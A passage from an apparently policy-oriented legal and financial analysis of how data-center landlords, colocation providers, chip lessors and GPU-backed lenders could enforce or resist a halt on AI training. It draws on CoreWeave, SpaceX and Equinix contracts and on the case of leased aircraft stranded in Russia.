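A retail provider may be able to create a new ground for suspension. For example, Equinix could post a rule that requires customers to obey any halt declared by a named body. It would have a good argument that the rule added a requirement without conflicting with existing agreements. Switch could do this even more easily, because its policy takes precedence over anything the customer signed.

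These powers are common in the industry. QTS can change its *Acceptable Use Policy* at any time with immediate effect, and changes to Markley's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) take effect once posted. Data Foundry's *Acceptable Use Policy* has largely the same wording as Switch's. Such terms date back to at least 2018, when Cyxtera's *Acceptable Use Policy* let the provider change the rules without notice, suspend service for illegal activity without warning and enforce the policy through self-help. Centersquare took over many of Cyxtera's data centers, and its *Acceptable Use Policies* still included the old document for Cyxtera's former customers in late 2024.

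Courts may limit how far providers can use these powers. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a change in terms that the customer never had a fair chance to see, and many states require a party to use contractual discretion in good faith. A neocloud could raise both objections to a sudden ban on its entire business. A rule that followed a government order would be much easier to defend than one Equinix made on its own initiative.

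Customers with bargaining power also negotiate these terms away. *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises customers to seek objective triggers, cure periods and limits on a provider's right to act on financial concerns. Pillsbury thinks heavy customization is probably worthwhile for a dense AI installation. Equinix's contract for state and local governments allows policy changes only with written notice and a contract amendment. The published policies are therefore most reliable as a guide to how providers treat small operators with a few racks.

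Morgan Lewis also notes that some providers may suspend or terminate service because of perceived financial risk. If a halt stopped a neocloud's income, its provider might demand payment in advance and then suspend service when the neocloud couldn't pay, even though the halt itself gave the provider no right to do so.

#### The price of a wrongful suspension

Under standard terms, a provider owes little for a mistake. Centersquare's liability is generally limited to three months of fees for the affected service, and the customer can't claim lost profits. A neocloud that paid $150,000 a month could recover at most $450,000, however much revenue it lost. For a power failure, Equinix usually credits one-thirtieth of the monthly power charge for each affected cabinet, plus the same amount for every further full hour, up to one month's charges. A court might refuse to apply such limits to a deliberate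 and unjustified cut-off, but few small operators could afford to wait for the ruling.

Customers can also lose access to their hardware. Equinix's contract for state and local governments lets the company keep a customer's equipment in the building if the customer fails to pay. In the federal version, this clause is optional and the suspension is temporary. At Ellendale, by contrast, the landlord has given up its lien.

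### An appeal, an order to the tenant and an order to the landlord

The two kinds of contract lead to different outcomes when someone calls for a halt. The table covers the case where the tenant wants to keep running and the landlord is able to cut the power.

| Situation | Lease like CoreWeave's | Retail colocation |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary appeal | The landlord would be in breach if it acted | The provider may be able to act under a broad policy, but has no duty to |
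| A government order to the tenant | The landlord may start the default process, but would probably be in breach if it cut power first | The provider may usually act, often without notice, but has no contractual duty to |
| A government order to the landlord | The landlord must act and is probably not in breach | The provider must act, and its terms usually excuse it |

#### A voluntary appeal

If several governments asked AI companies to stop training for 30 days, with no law requiring it, Applied Digital's subsidiary could pass the request on to its tenant, CoreWeave. If it cut the power instead, CoreWeave could ask a court to order the power back on, claim damages and, if the landlord didn't fix the breach, end the lease. Losing the tenant would hurt the landlord much more than the damages, which might be smaller than expected because the lease excludes lost profits and income and has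 a cap of unknown size.

The landlord couldn't just wait for the lease to expire either. CoreWeave can extend it three times, by five years each time, as long as it isn't in default when it does so. With all three extensions, it could keep the building for about 30 years.

Whether a retail colocation provider would be liable for cutting off a tenant depends partly on who asked it to. Centersquare isn't liable for failures due to causes beyond its reasonable control, which include a "request of any government entity". EvoSwitch's *EVO US v2019.1 Services Specification* (2019) similarly excludes interruptions caused by a government request from the service failures EvoSwitch is responsible for. A formal government request might therefore protect these providers almost as well as an order, though Centersquare's customer would reply that a request the company was free to refuse wasn't beyond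 its control. An appeal from scientists would give neither company this protection.

Equinix might rely on its reputation clause, especially if public opinion had turned sharply against companies that kept training. But its policy concerns harmful use by the customer, and ordinary AI work that Equinix welcomed a month earlier does not clearly fit that description. Switch would probably need to amend its policy before it acted. All of these providers would be turning away paying customers to support a halt that their competitors might ignore.

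#### A government order to the tenant

If an order names CoreWeave but not its landlord, CoreWeave breaches the lease by continuing to operate, but the landlord still has to give notice and wait before ending the lease. If the cure period were 30 days, as it is for most breaches in Equinix's government contracts, a 30-day halt would be over before the landlord could end the lease. Cutting the power before then would be legally risky. The landlord could argue that its promise of quiet enjoyment doesn't protect illegal use, since that promise is subject to the other terms of the lease. CoreWeave could answer that the landlord had skipped the agreed procedure for breaches. The landlord's separate promise about utilities would strengthen CoreWeave's case.

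A retail provider can cut off a customer much faster. Centersquare may suspend service without notice as soon as it learns of the violation, and the Equinix, Switch and Digital Realty policies forbid illegal use. None of these terms requires the provider to act, though the law behind the order might make it an offense to keep helping the customer.

The provider first has to know about the violation. Equinix doesn't monitor its customers' equipment, and Switch has no access to its customers' systems or data. An authority could partly solve this problem by sending the provider a copy of the order and evidence that the customer was ignoring it. Centersquare, for example, would then find it hard to deny knowing about the violation.

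An order might instead be addressed to the neocloud's own customer, such as an AI developer. The Equinix, Switch and Digital Realty policies hold the colocation customer, here the neocloud, responsible for what its users do, so a prohibited training run by the developer counts as the neocloud's violation. The Ellendale lease is less clear. It requires CoreWeave to ensure that its own use and that of its "Tenant Parties" comply with the law. Tenant Parties include contractors and licensees, but the lease defines ordinary customers separately. CoreWeave might therefore deny that it was in breach if only its customer had received an order.

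#### A government order to the landlord

A valid order to cut the power binds the landlord whatever its contracts say, but the tenant might still be able to sue afterward. Equinix's contract for state and local governments and Centersquare's agreement both treat government orders as force majeure, so their customers would have little to claim. The Ellendale lease also excuses either side for force majeure, though Applied Digital redacted the definition. Such definitions usually include government orders. Even if this one didn't, American contract law generally excuses a party when an order makes performance illegal, unless the party brought the order on itself. The landlord would therefore have a weaker defense if it had asked for the order, particularly because it promised not to help bring about restrictions on the site.

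Force majeure doesn't excuse payment under either Equinix's contract or the Ellendale lease. Equinix's customers would owe their fees throughout the halt, and CoreWeave would probably owe its rent too, unless Schedule F or another withheld term provides relief. Landlords would therefore have less reason to resist an order than if the halt stopped their income. That would hold only while their tenants could pay, and a small operator with no revenue might run out of cash within weeks.

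The order would also have to name the right company. At Ellendale, the immediate landlord is a subsidiary that rents the land from another subsidiary, and an order to the parent might be delayed while the companies settled who had to carry it out. If CoreWeave had taken over the electricity contract, an order for the landlord to end the utility supply would fail, but an order to open the breakers inside the building could still work. Retail sites can involve a second landlord, because Equinix rents some of its buildings and its customers' rights are subject to those leases. An order to Equinix could single out one customer's cabinets, but the building's owner might be able to comply only by shutting down every customer inside.

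## What owners of leased chips can take back or disable

A hardware lessor owns the chips but has few physical controls over them, because they sit in someone else's building and the neocloud's staff hold the passwords. The lessor's legal rights are strong, but most apply only once the neocloud defaults.

### When a lease is really a loan

In a true lease, the lessor expects to get the equipment back while it is still worth something. Under many other contracts called leases, the customer pays the full price over time and keeps the equipment, and the lessor holds title only as security, so the contract is effectively a loan. According to ELFA, the trade association of American equipment lessors, a contract titled "Lease Agreement" is not necessarily a lease. The legal test is in section 1-203 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that American states have adopted with small variations.

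The New York version is the New York State Senate's *Lease Distinguished From Security Interest* (2014). It treats a lease as a loan if the lessee can't terminate its duty to pay and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The lease lasts at least as long as the equipment's remaining economic life.
- The lessee must renew for the rest of that life, or must become the owner.
- The lessee may renew for the rest of that life at no cost or a nominal one.
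- The lessee may buy the equipment at no cost or a nominal one.

A purchase price is nominal if it is less than the lessee could expect to spend performing the lease if it didn't buy, but not if it is set at the market value on the day of purchase. If none of the four conditions holds, a court looks at all the facts, but a lease isn't a loan just because the lessee pays for tax, insurance and maintenance.

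An Iowa court applied the test to a beverage cart that the customer could buy for $1 at the end of the term, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. The lessor argued that both sides had intended a lease, but the court held that their intent didn't matter and that the deal was a sale with a security interest.

For AI chips, the first condition may matter as much as the price of the option. A five-year lease can be a true lease if both sides expect at signing that the chips will earn money for six years, but the same contract is a loan if they expect four. CoreWeave assumes six years in its accounts, which some investors think is far too long.

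True lessors and secured lenders have nearly the same rights to repossess and disable equipment, so the distinction between them makes less difference to a halt. It matters most after repossession, when a true lessor can keep the chips or lease them to someone else, while a secured lender that sells them generally has to pay the borrower any money left after the debt is repaid. The distinction also affects what happens in bankruptcy.

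### While the neocloud pays its rent

Owning the chips gives a lessor very little say over what they compute, because the lessee has bought the right to use them for the whole term. Under the New York State Senate's *Warranties Against Interference and Against Infringement*, every lease of goods includes a promise that no claim arising from the lessor's acts will interfere with the lessee's use. So if the lessor defaulted on the loan it used to buy the chips, its lenders should not be able to stop a neocloud that was paying its rent. Commercial leases usually add an express promise of quiet enjoyment, like the one in CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale. A lessor that disabled a paying customer's chips to support a voluntary halt would almost certainly break that promise.

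The lessee has a matching duty to keep paying whatever happens, known as a "hell-or-high-water" obligation. The UCC imposes it in a finance lease, where the lessor mainly provides the money, buying equipment the lessee has chosen from a supplier. Under the New York State Senate's *Irrevocable Promises* (2014), the lessee's promises become irrevocable once it accepts the goods, and it can be excused from them only if the party it owes them to consents. Contracts often include the same term, so it can also apply to disguised loans.

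A neocloud would therefore owe rent throughout a government halt. As long as it kept paying, the lessor, like a landlord, would have little reason to oppose the halt and no reason to help enforce it.

### After a default

The New York State Senate lists remedies for lessors that include canceling the lease, withholding undelivered equipment, taking back equipment already delivered, and selling the equipment and claiming damages. Withholding deliveries could matter a lot to a neocloud that is still growing, and the lessor can do it without access to a data hall. A lessor may also refuse to deliver if it discovers that the lessee is insolvent.

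A missed payment opens these remedies, subject to any cure period in the lease. It is less clear that defying a halt order would. For defaults other than non-payment and similar failures, the New York State Senate's *Lessor's Right to Possession of Goods* (2014) allows repossession only if the lease provides for it or the default substantially reduces the value of the lease to the lessor. A neocloud that runs a prohibited model but pays on time might not reduce that value at all, unless the government was likely to confiscate the chips. The lessor would be much safer if the lease required lawful use and made any violation an event of default. Equipment leases commonly require lawful use, but a lessor with the right to act on a violation can still choose not to.

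Repossession could work against a halt. If a small operator obeys the order, loses its income and misses its lease payments, the lessor can take the chips and lease them to another operator, perhaps in a country where the halt doesn't apply.

### Removing chips without a court order

American law lets lessors and secured lenders use self-help, which means enforcing a right without first going to court, as long as they don't breach the peace. The rule for lenders is section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, and the rule for lessors is almost identical. Clifford Chance's *Enforcing Security Interests under Article 9 of the UCC* points out that the code doesn't define a breach of the peace, so courts have decided case by case. In 1970 the Ohio Supreme Court asked whether an act was likely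 to provoke violence, and held that a creditor breached the peace by refusing to stop and leave when told to.

This rule makes self-help almost useless against a neocloud that resists. The lessor's crew would have to get through the landlord's locked doors, and the neocloud's staff could end the attempt by telling them to leave. The lessor could arrange access with the landlord in advance, but the landlord also has obligations to the tenant. Without the neocloud's cooperation, the lessor would need a court order, which a judge may grant within days if the default is clear. A sheriff or marshal can enforce the order over the neocloud's objections.

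Removing a large cluster takes much longer than getting the order. Ellendale's estimated 150,000 GPUs would fill roughly 2,100 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, each weighing more than a tonne and connected to a liquid-cooling system. Disconnecting and removing 40 racks a day would take more than seven weeks. A 2 MW site is far easier to clear because its roughly 770 chips would fit in fewer than 100 ordinary eight-GPU servers. A small crew could load those onto trucks in a day or two.

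### Disabling chips where they stand

Both statutes also let a lessor or secured lender leave equipment in place after a default and make it unusable, which suits a halt much better than removing it. Clifford Chance considers this especially useful where size, weight or location makes removal impractical, and all three apply to a large AI cluster. Staff could unplug power cables, remove a few essential parts or lock the machines' management software. Most of these steps are reversible, so a lessor could restore service when the halt ended.

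The same limit on self-help applies to disabling chips, and doing so physically still requires someone to enter the hall. If a lessor instead sends a command from another city, no confrontation can occur, so a test based on the risk of violence would allow almost any remote disabling.

American courts have looked instead at what the customer agreed to. In 1988 a federal court in Oklahoma blocked a software supplier from triggering shutdown code that its customer, Franks & Son, hadn't known about when it signed. In 1991 a federal court in Minnesota accepted a remote shutdown in a case involving American Computer Trust Leasing, where the customers had stopped paying and the contract let the supplier stop service. In the best-known case, in 1990, the software supplier Logisticon dialed into the computers of the cosmetics company Revlon during a payment dispute and disabled its programs. Revlon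 sued, and the companies settled on undisclosed terms without a ruling.

On the safest reading of these cases, a creditor needs a clear contractual right and a real default, and should give notice. A lessor that entered a neocloud's systems without that right might also violate the federal law against damaging computers without authorization.

The law professor Juliet Moringiello argues for firmer rules on remote disabling. According to the abstract of Moringiello's article in The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, remote disabling should be a permitted remedy, but breach of the peace is the wrong limit for it. Moringiello looks for better limits in car loans, evictions and the law on disabling software. California, for example, requires some used-car dealers to give a final warning at least 48 hours before disabling a car and to let the driver restart it for 24 hours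 in an emergency. Similar rules for data centers could give a hospital time to move its model, but they would also give a neocloud two days to move a prohibited model.

American Bankruptcy Institute conference materials (2024), which reprint Moringiello's article, also raise the concern that the mere ability to disable an asset works as a threat in debt collection. An AI developer with valuable training runs and its neocloud would both have good reason to refuse a contract term that allows the chips to be disabled.

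No GPU lease or loan is publicly known to give the owner or lender the right to disable the chips remotely. An unpublished contract could include this right, but the owner or lender would also need working technical access, either through the neocloud's management systems or through features the chip vendor built in.

### SpaceX's $51.3 billion lease

The largest chip lease so far is the one SpaceX signed on December 1, 2026, with a company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo. SpaceX isn't mainly a neocloud, though it sells computing time. *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported leases of slightly more than five years when SpaceX announced the plan in October. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) sets out the final terms from a December 4 filing. The lessor will buy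 up to $51.3 billion of equipment in batches, and SpaceX will pay 15% of each batch's cost before the purchase. SpaceX will then repay one-nineteenth of the remaining cost every quarter, plus interest at about 8.28%. Once it has paid everything, it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum.

That option very probably makes the deal a loan under section 1-203. SpaceX can leave early only by paying the outstanding balance and an extra "make-whole" amount, and a court is unlikely to treat that as a real right to terminate. *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026) describes the Apollo vehicle as holding the chips' residual value, but nearly all of that value will go to SpaceX if it completes its payments. *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) reports that SpaceX recorded an earlier lease of AI equipment from Valor Equity Partners as $4.5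 billion of debt, although accounting rules and the UCC use different tests.

The lessor has little leverage as long as SpaceX keeps paying. Second Order by TKN estimates payments of about $3.2 billion a quarter once every batch is running, so a 30-day halt would cost SpaceX about $1.1 billion in rent for idle machines. The part of SpaceX that sells AI services and computing took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX could probably keep paying through a month's halt, so the lessor would have no default to act on.

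A default would leave the lessor with a difficult choice about whether to remove and sell the chips. If SpaceX stopped paying for a $1 billion batch after two years, it would have repaid 8 of the 19 installments on $850 million, leaving about $492 million. To recover that from a sale, the lessor would have to get almost half the chips' original price. Faisal reports that the rating agency KBRA has called the GPUs' forced-sale value uncertain. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* (2026) argues that the central question for such deals is whether customers would still pay an attractive price for the capacity, and that revenue depends on the site as well as the chips. A lessor that removed chips from a powered hall would lose part of what made them valuable.

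Interest rates suggest that investors rely more on the company making the payments than on the hardware. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares a rate of about 7% on CoreWeave debt backed by Meta's contract with 8.28% for SpaceX and 12.3% to 16.9% on equipment loans to Fermi, a less established developer.

Some of SpaceX's creditors have thought about how they would recover the chips. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that they worried SpaceX might send the chips into orbit and that the lease might not contain a written promise to keep them on Earth. SpaceX can select the data centers, and the December filing doesn't name them. A lessor asked to enforce a halt would first need to know where its chips were.

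### Anthropic's TPUs and the lessors of small operators

The company that leases Google's TPUs to Anthropic has a contract with Anthropic, which decides what the chips compute, and not with Fluidstack, which runs them. That is a better starting point for enforcing a halt than a contract with a neocloud that can't see the workload. But if Anthropic defaulted, the lessor would need Fluidstack's cooperation, and perhaps the landlord's, to reach the chips. The full lease doesn't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic can buy the TPUs cheaply when the lease ends or whether Fluidstack has promised the lessor access.

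Small operators use a different part of the leasing market, in which banks, independent leasing companies and the finance arms of server makers, such as Dell Financial Services and HPE Financial Services, lease equipment to ordinary businesses. These lessors commonly let the customer choose between an option to buy the equipment for $1 and an option to buy it at fair market value. Under the UCC, a lease with the $1 option is a loan, while one with the fair-market-value option is often a true lease.

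These lessors may have more power over their customers than Apollo's vehicle has over SpaceX. They usually write the contract, and standard forms often require lawful use, fix the equipment's location and permit inspections. Their customers also have less cash, so they would soon miss payments during a halt. However, lessors often sell their leases to banks or investors, who can then enforce the customer's promises. An authority that wanted a small operator's lessor to act might first have to find out who had bought the lease. Many operators own their servers outright and have no lessor.

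### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

The largest recent test of whether owners can recover leased equipment on a government's orders involved passenger aircraft. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing 515 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, from foreign companies, according to the aviation data firm Cirium. On February 25 the European Union banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave lessors until March 28 to end existing leases. Many of the largest lessors were based in Ireland, so they had to comply.

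Foreign lessors of aircraft in Russia had clear title and a legal duty to end the leases, but Russia acted faster, and more than 400 of the aircraft stayed there. A Russian ban on exporting aircraft took effect on March 10. Bermuda, where many of the aircraft were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates on March 12, but they kept flying inside Russia. A Russian law of March 14 let airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register.

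AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, had leased 135 aircraft to Russian airlines. It recovered 22, all from outside Russia, and recorded a loss of about $2.7 billion on its Russian business. The leases and the reason for ending them were much the same for all 135, so location seems to explain most of the difference. Lessors could recover an aircraft at a foreign airport if local courts and officials cooperated, but they could not recover an aircraft parked in Moscow.

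Insurers later covered some of the losses. On June 11, 2025, the High Court in London ruled for AerCap and several other lessors in claims worth roughly $4.5 billion. It found that they had lost the aircraft when Russia's export ban took effect on March 10, 2022, 18 days before the EU's deadline. Because the Russian state had caused the loss, the war-risk insurers had to pay, and AerCap was due about $1.035 billion. The insurance payouts did not ground any aircraft. In a separate settlement in 2023, AerCap received $645 million for 17 aircraft and five spare engines, which the Russian side then kept.

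A halt in a cooperative country would avoid the main obstacle the aircraft lessors faced. The government would want the machines to stop, and its courts and police could help a lessor with the right to repossess or disable them. Chips are also easier to seize than aircraft in the short term, because a neocloud would need weeks to move a large cluster, while Russian airlines could fly their aircraft home in hours.

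Chips in a country that opposed the halt would be harder to recover than the aircraft were. An aircraft has a registration number and appears on public tracking sites, but a few hundred GPUs can be hidden in an unmarked building. Russian airlines kept foreign jets in service for years after Boeing and Airbus withdrew support, even though aircraft need regular inspections and certified parts. Chips can run for years with much less maintenance.

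The EU's month-long wind-down also gave Russia time to close its borders to departing aircraft. A lessor that can disable chips remotely would have to do so before a hostile government could disconnect them from the internet. Under the UCC, the lessor would normally have to wait for a default, so it would need a lease or a government order that let it act sooner.

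## What GPU-backed lenders can do after a default

A lender with a claim on a neocloud's chips has nearly the same rights to repossess or disable them as a lessor. It also has some control over the customer's money, which most lessors lack. CoreWeave has filed several of its loan agreements with the US securities regulator, so outsiders can check what its lenders may do. The fullest evidence is its *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan signed on May 15.

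### How a delayed-draw loan works

CoreWeave's large loans are delayed-draw term loans. The lenders promise a fixed amount, the borrower takes it in stages as equipment arrives, and it then repays the total over several years. The May loan works like this:

1. CoreWeave set up a borrowing subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, which may do little except serve two customer contracts.
2. The subsidiary pledged its servers, the customer contracts and its bank accounts to the lenders. Its holding company pledged all the shares in it.
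3. The subsidiary could draw money as servers arrived. The lenders would fund about 71% of the cost, and for nearly all the equipment they would pay only once it was at or near the data center and the hall had power.
4. The customers' payments go into an account that CoreWeave's subsidiary runs in normal times. Under a "springing" control agreement, the lenders' agent can take the account over.
5. Money leaves that account in a fixed order.

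Lawyers call this order of payments a waterfall. Operating costs due within the next 60 days come first, including rent and electricity. The agents' fees follow, then interest, then principal, then a top-up of a cash reserve. CoreWeave's fee for managing the subsidiary comes near the end, and CoreWeave can take out whatever is left only if nothing is in default. The landlord therefore gets its rent before the lenders get any interest, so following the normal payment order keeps the power on.

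Two agents act for the lenders. The administrative agent, a Morgan Stanley company, handles draws, payments and notices. The collateral agent, U.S. Bank Trust Company, holds the security and would enforce it.

### What counts as a default

The May loan gives the borrower time to fix most events of default. The table lists the events of default that an AI halt is most likely to trigger.

| Event | Time before it becomes an event of default |
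|---|---|
| Missed principal | Until 30 days after the payment date, if CoreWeave puts in new equity |
| Missed interest | Three business days, or the same 30 days if CoreWeave puts in new equity |
| Cash reserve below the required level | 15 business days |
| Breach of a law or government order, if the harm is serious enough | 30 days after the borrower learns of it or receives notice |
| Customer contract or data-center lease suspended or blocked by a court | 90 days to replace it |
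| Customer contract or data-center lease terminated in full | None |
| Loan money used in violation of sanctions | None |

A halt order could easily suspend a customer contract. The subsidiary could remedy this by replacing it with a contract on similar terms with a comparable customer, but that would be very hard if the halt covered the whole industry. However, 90 days is a long time for a halt to last. A 30-day halt would end before the 90 days ran out, and the lenders would have little reason to act over a contract that was running again.

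The risk to lenders also depends on the kind of order. Suppose a government forbids Meta to train a certain model but lets the cluster keep running. CoreWeave can still offer working chips, and under take-or-pay terms Meta might owe the full price for capacity it isn't allowed to use. The lenders would then see no missed payment. An order to switch off the cluster would threaten their income much more directly.

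#### Breaking the law

The subsidiary promised to comply with all laws and government orders that apply to it or its property. This is a weaker promise to obey a halt than the one in CoreWeave's Ellendale lease, because it has an exception for violations that would not reasonably be expected to have a "material adverse effect", meaning serious harm to the subsidiary's business or finances, to its ability to pay or to the lenders' rights.

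A neocloud that defied a halt might therefore not breach its loan if it faced only a modest fine, but it probably would if the authorities could seize the chips. If the order named only CoreWeave, a breach would be less certain, because the promise covers the borrowing subsidiary and the companies below it, while CoreWeave itself runs the machines under a management agreement.

A clause titled "Illegality" protects lenders if a new law makes it unlawful for a bank to lend at a rate based on SOFR, the benchmark for overnight dollar borrowing. The bank can then stop making such loans and may be able to demand repayment. It must first try to move the loan to another of its offices, and the borrower can switch new loans to a different interest rate. A bank might try to use this clause if a law banned lending to AI companies altogether, but the clause is clearly meant for something narrower, and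 a law that broad would override the contract anyway.

Regulators could also make such loans more expensive for banks, for example by requiring more capital against them. The subsidiary would then have to cover the extra cost, provided the bank also charged similar borrowers for it. This would discourage new lending but give banks no reason to stop a cluster already running.

The sanctions terms are much stricter. Using loan money to fund business with a person on a US sanctions list, in violation of the sanctions, is an event of default with no cure period, and lenders don't have to show that it caused harm. Lenders would therefore have a faster remedy if a government enforced a halt by adding the operators or customers who defied it to the list than if it only issued an order. Even then, CoreWeave could argue that money it spent on servers before the listing had not gone to a sanctioned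 person.

#### Whose fault a halt would be

Except in bankruptcy, the May lenders may use their main remedies only after an event of default "caused by" the borrower or its subsidiaries. If a government switched off the cluster and the subsidiary then missed a payment, CoreWeave could argue that the government had caused the default. The lenders would reply that the subsidiary had failed to pay, whatever the reason. The lenders' argument seems stronger, since loans normally put the risk of lost income on the borrower, but the dispute could last longer than the halt. Blaming the government would be hopeless for a borrower that had lost its chips for defying an order.

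### Who decides to enforce

No single bank can enforce the May loan. The administrative agent must act if lenders holding more than half of the loans and commitments ask it to. It can then cancel any undrawn commitments, demand immediate repayment and tell the collateral agent to enforce the security.

The lenders who hold that vote can change from week to week, because investors can trade their shares of the loan. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), this was the first publicly syndicated loan of its kind, meaning that the arranging banks offered it to a wide range of investors. An authority that wanted a majority to act might need to persuade dozens of funds with no particular interest in AI policy, though it could identify them from the register of lenders that the agents keep.

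A lender can do almost nothing by itself to support a halt. Each lender is responsible only for its own share of a draw. If it refuses to pay that share when the borrower has met the conditions, it becomes a "Defaulting Lender" after two business days. CoreWeave's subsidiary can then force it to sell its position, and its vote is restricted in the meantime. A lender that disagrees with the majority about whether the borrower has met the conditions can be forced to sell in the same way, as long as no event of default exists.

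Some institutions have roles in several of CoreWeave's loans. The Japanese bank MUFG helped arrange the March, May and August 2026 loans, and U.S. Bank companies act as collateral agent for the March and May loans and for one from 2024. An agent carries out the lenders' instructions and can't call a default just because it wants a halt, so its role in several loans doesn't make it a choke point.

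### The lenders' powers, from fastest to slowest

| Power | What the lenders need | Likely speed | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new draws | A default, even one still within its cure period | Immediate, at the next request | Installed chips keep running; later ones may never arrive |
| Trap cash | The same, to stop payments to CoreWeave | By the next monthly payment date | Nothing |
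| Accelerate the debt | An event of default and a majority vote | Days to weeks after the event of default | Nothing |
| Replace the operator | Control of the subsidiary, a willing operator and access to the halls | Weeks to months | They keep running, perhaps after an interruption |
| Foreclose | An event of default, a majority vote and often a court | Weeks for the shares; months to move a large cluster | They change owner and may stay where they are |

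None of these powers switches off a chip directly.

#### Refusing draws and trapping cash

The lenders can stop paying out very quickly, because each draw is conditional on there being no default, even one the borrower still has time to cure. A suspended customer contract would probably be enough to block draws on the first day. Only a majority of the lenders can waive the condition, so draws stay blocked if they don't vote to do so.

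Lenders lose this power, however, once the period for drawing on a loan ends. The last day to draw on the May loan was September 30, 2026, so its lenders have no more money to withhold. CoreWeave can draw on its $8.5 billion March loan until June 2027, so if those lenders refused to release money, planned halls could still sit empty.

Cash trapping also starts without a vote. After a default, money that would have gone to CoreWeave at the end of the waterfall stays in the subsidiary's accounts. CoreWeave loses its profit from the cluster, but rent and electricity are still paid first.

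If the collateral agent took over the main account, the lenders could in theory stop paying for electricity. The landlord could then begin its own default process against the tenant, and the machines might eventually lose power. This is the closest the lenders come to being able to shut the machines down. It would take at least as long as the landlord's cure period and would destroy the income the lenders were trying to protect.

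#### Accelerating the debt

Acceleration makes the whole loan due at once. In the first year of the May loan, it also adds a "make-whole" payment, roughly the present value of the interest the lenders would have earned until 2031. The charge falls to 2% of the loan in the second year and 1% in the third. A subsidiary whose chips no longer bring in revenue couldn't pay any of this. Acceleration therefore mainly strengthens the lenders' position in negotiations, by giving them a much larger claim against CoreWeave, which has guaranteed this loan.

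#### Taking over the cluster

The lenders' best option after a default is probably to take the shares in the borrowing subsidiary and leave the servers where they are. They would still need a replacement operator for the cluster, which CoreWeave's staff run now. The covenants and remedies in the May agreement do not name one. A rival neocloud would be the obvious choice, but an industry-wide halt would bind the rival too.

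The lenders would also need the landlords to let them into the data centers. The May loan covers four sites, under one lease, one colocation license and two service agreements. CoreWeave's subsidiary had to use its best efforts to get the landlords to sign access agreements within 120 days of the first funding. Where the subsidiary didn't hold the lease itself, it had to make a reasonable effort to obtain letters giving the lenders a step-in right, meaning the right to take the tenant's place. The subsidiary only had to try in both cases, so a landlord could have refused without putting the loan in default. Part of the security is under Canadian law, so a US court order might not reach all of it.

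### How the loans of 2026 differ

CoreWeave borrowed on riskier terms over the course of 2026. The figures below come from its *Form 8-K* (2026) of March 31, its *Form 8-K* (2026) of May 18 and its August announcement (CoreWeave, 2026).

| | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Floating interest rate | SOFR plus 2.25% | SOFR plus 4.50% | SOFR plus 5.50% |
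| Customers | Meta | Two contracts, names withheld | Several, with contracts averaging about three years |
| Final repayment | March 2032 | November 2031 | After about five years |

The March loan depends heavily on one financially strong customer, Meta. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) puts the Meta contracts behind it at $19 billion or more, over twice the size of the loan. CoreWeave itself guarantees the debt only for specified "bad acts", which usually means things like fraud or misuse of the loan money. If a halt stopped Meta's payments, the lenders would have the chips and the contracts but probably no claim on CoreWeave's other assets.

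The May lenders have that wider claim because CoreWeave guaranteed their loan in full. They also require a higher debt service coverage ratio, which is customers' payments minus operating costs, divided by the interest and principal due over the same three months. The minimum is 1.35 for the May loan and 1.15 for the March loan, whose test begins in 2027.

If a halt stopped a cluster from earning anything for one month out of three, this ratio would fall by at least a third. The cluster would need a normal ratio of more than 2.0 to stay above a minimum of 1.35, or about 1.7 to stay above 1.15. The ratios needed are actually higher, because rent continues during the halt. But CoreWeave can fix a breach of the May test with new equity, and it normally has until about 75 days after the quarter ends.

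The August lenders took a different risk, because their loan outlasts the average customer contract by about two years and they are counting on CoreWeave to renew those contracts or find new customers. Moody's rated the August loan Ba2 and Fitch rated it BB+, both below investment grade. The March loan has an A3 from Moody's and, according to Kirkland & Ellis, an A (low) from DBRS. A long halt would worry the August lenders most, because it would use up the chips' highest-earning early years and CoreWeave would then have to attract its next customers with older hardware.

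Lambda's $926 million loan follows the same basic pattern but is less than a third the size of CoreWeave's May loan. Its default terms will probably stay private at least until Lambda goes public.

### A halt usually comes before the default

A default would develop slowly, as a simplified version of the August loan shows. Suppose the borrowing subsidiary has drawn all $2.6 billion, repays it in 54 equal monthly installments, and pays interest on the balance at an effective rate of 11% a year. In the first month it owes about $48 million of principal and $24 million of interest, a total of $72 million.

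Suppose also that a halt begins on March 1, 2027, just before that first installment, that every customer stops paying the same day, and that the subsidiary has no other costs. This example uses the May loan's reserve requirement and deadlines. The reserve must cover the next three months of interest and one month of principal, about $118 million in total.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The halt begins and income stops |
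| March 19 | The reserve covers the $72 million payment and falls to $46 million |
| April 9 | Last day for CoreWeave to add about $71 million to the reserve; otherwise an event of default |
| April 21 | Without that money, the next payment is about $25 million short |
| May 21 | Last day for CoreWeave to make up the missed payment with new equity |
| May 30 | The 90 days to replace a suspended customer contract end |

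The first event of default would occur on about April 9, nearly six weeks after the halt began, so a 30-day halt would already be over. CoreWeave could probably find $71 million to protect a single loan, which would delay the default further. Protecting every loan at once would be much harder. By August, CoreWeave had secured more than $30 billion of debt and equity in 2026.

Rent and insurance would shorten this timetable by draining the reserve alongside the loan payments, although the electricity bill would fall. But some customers pay in arrears and would still owe money for February.

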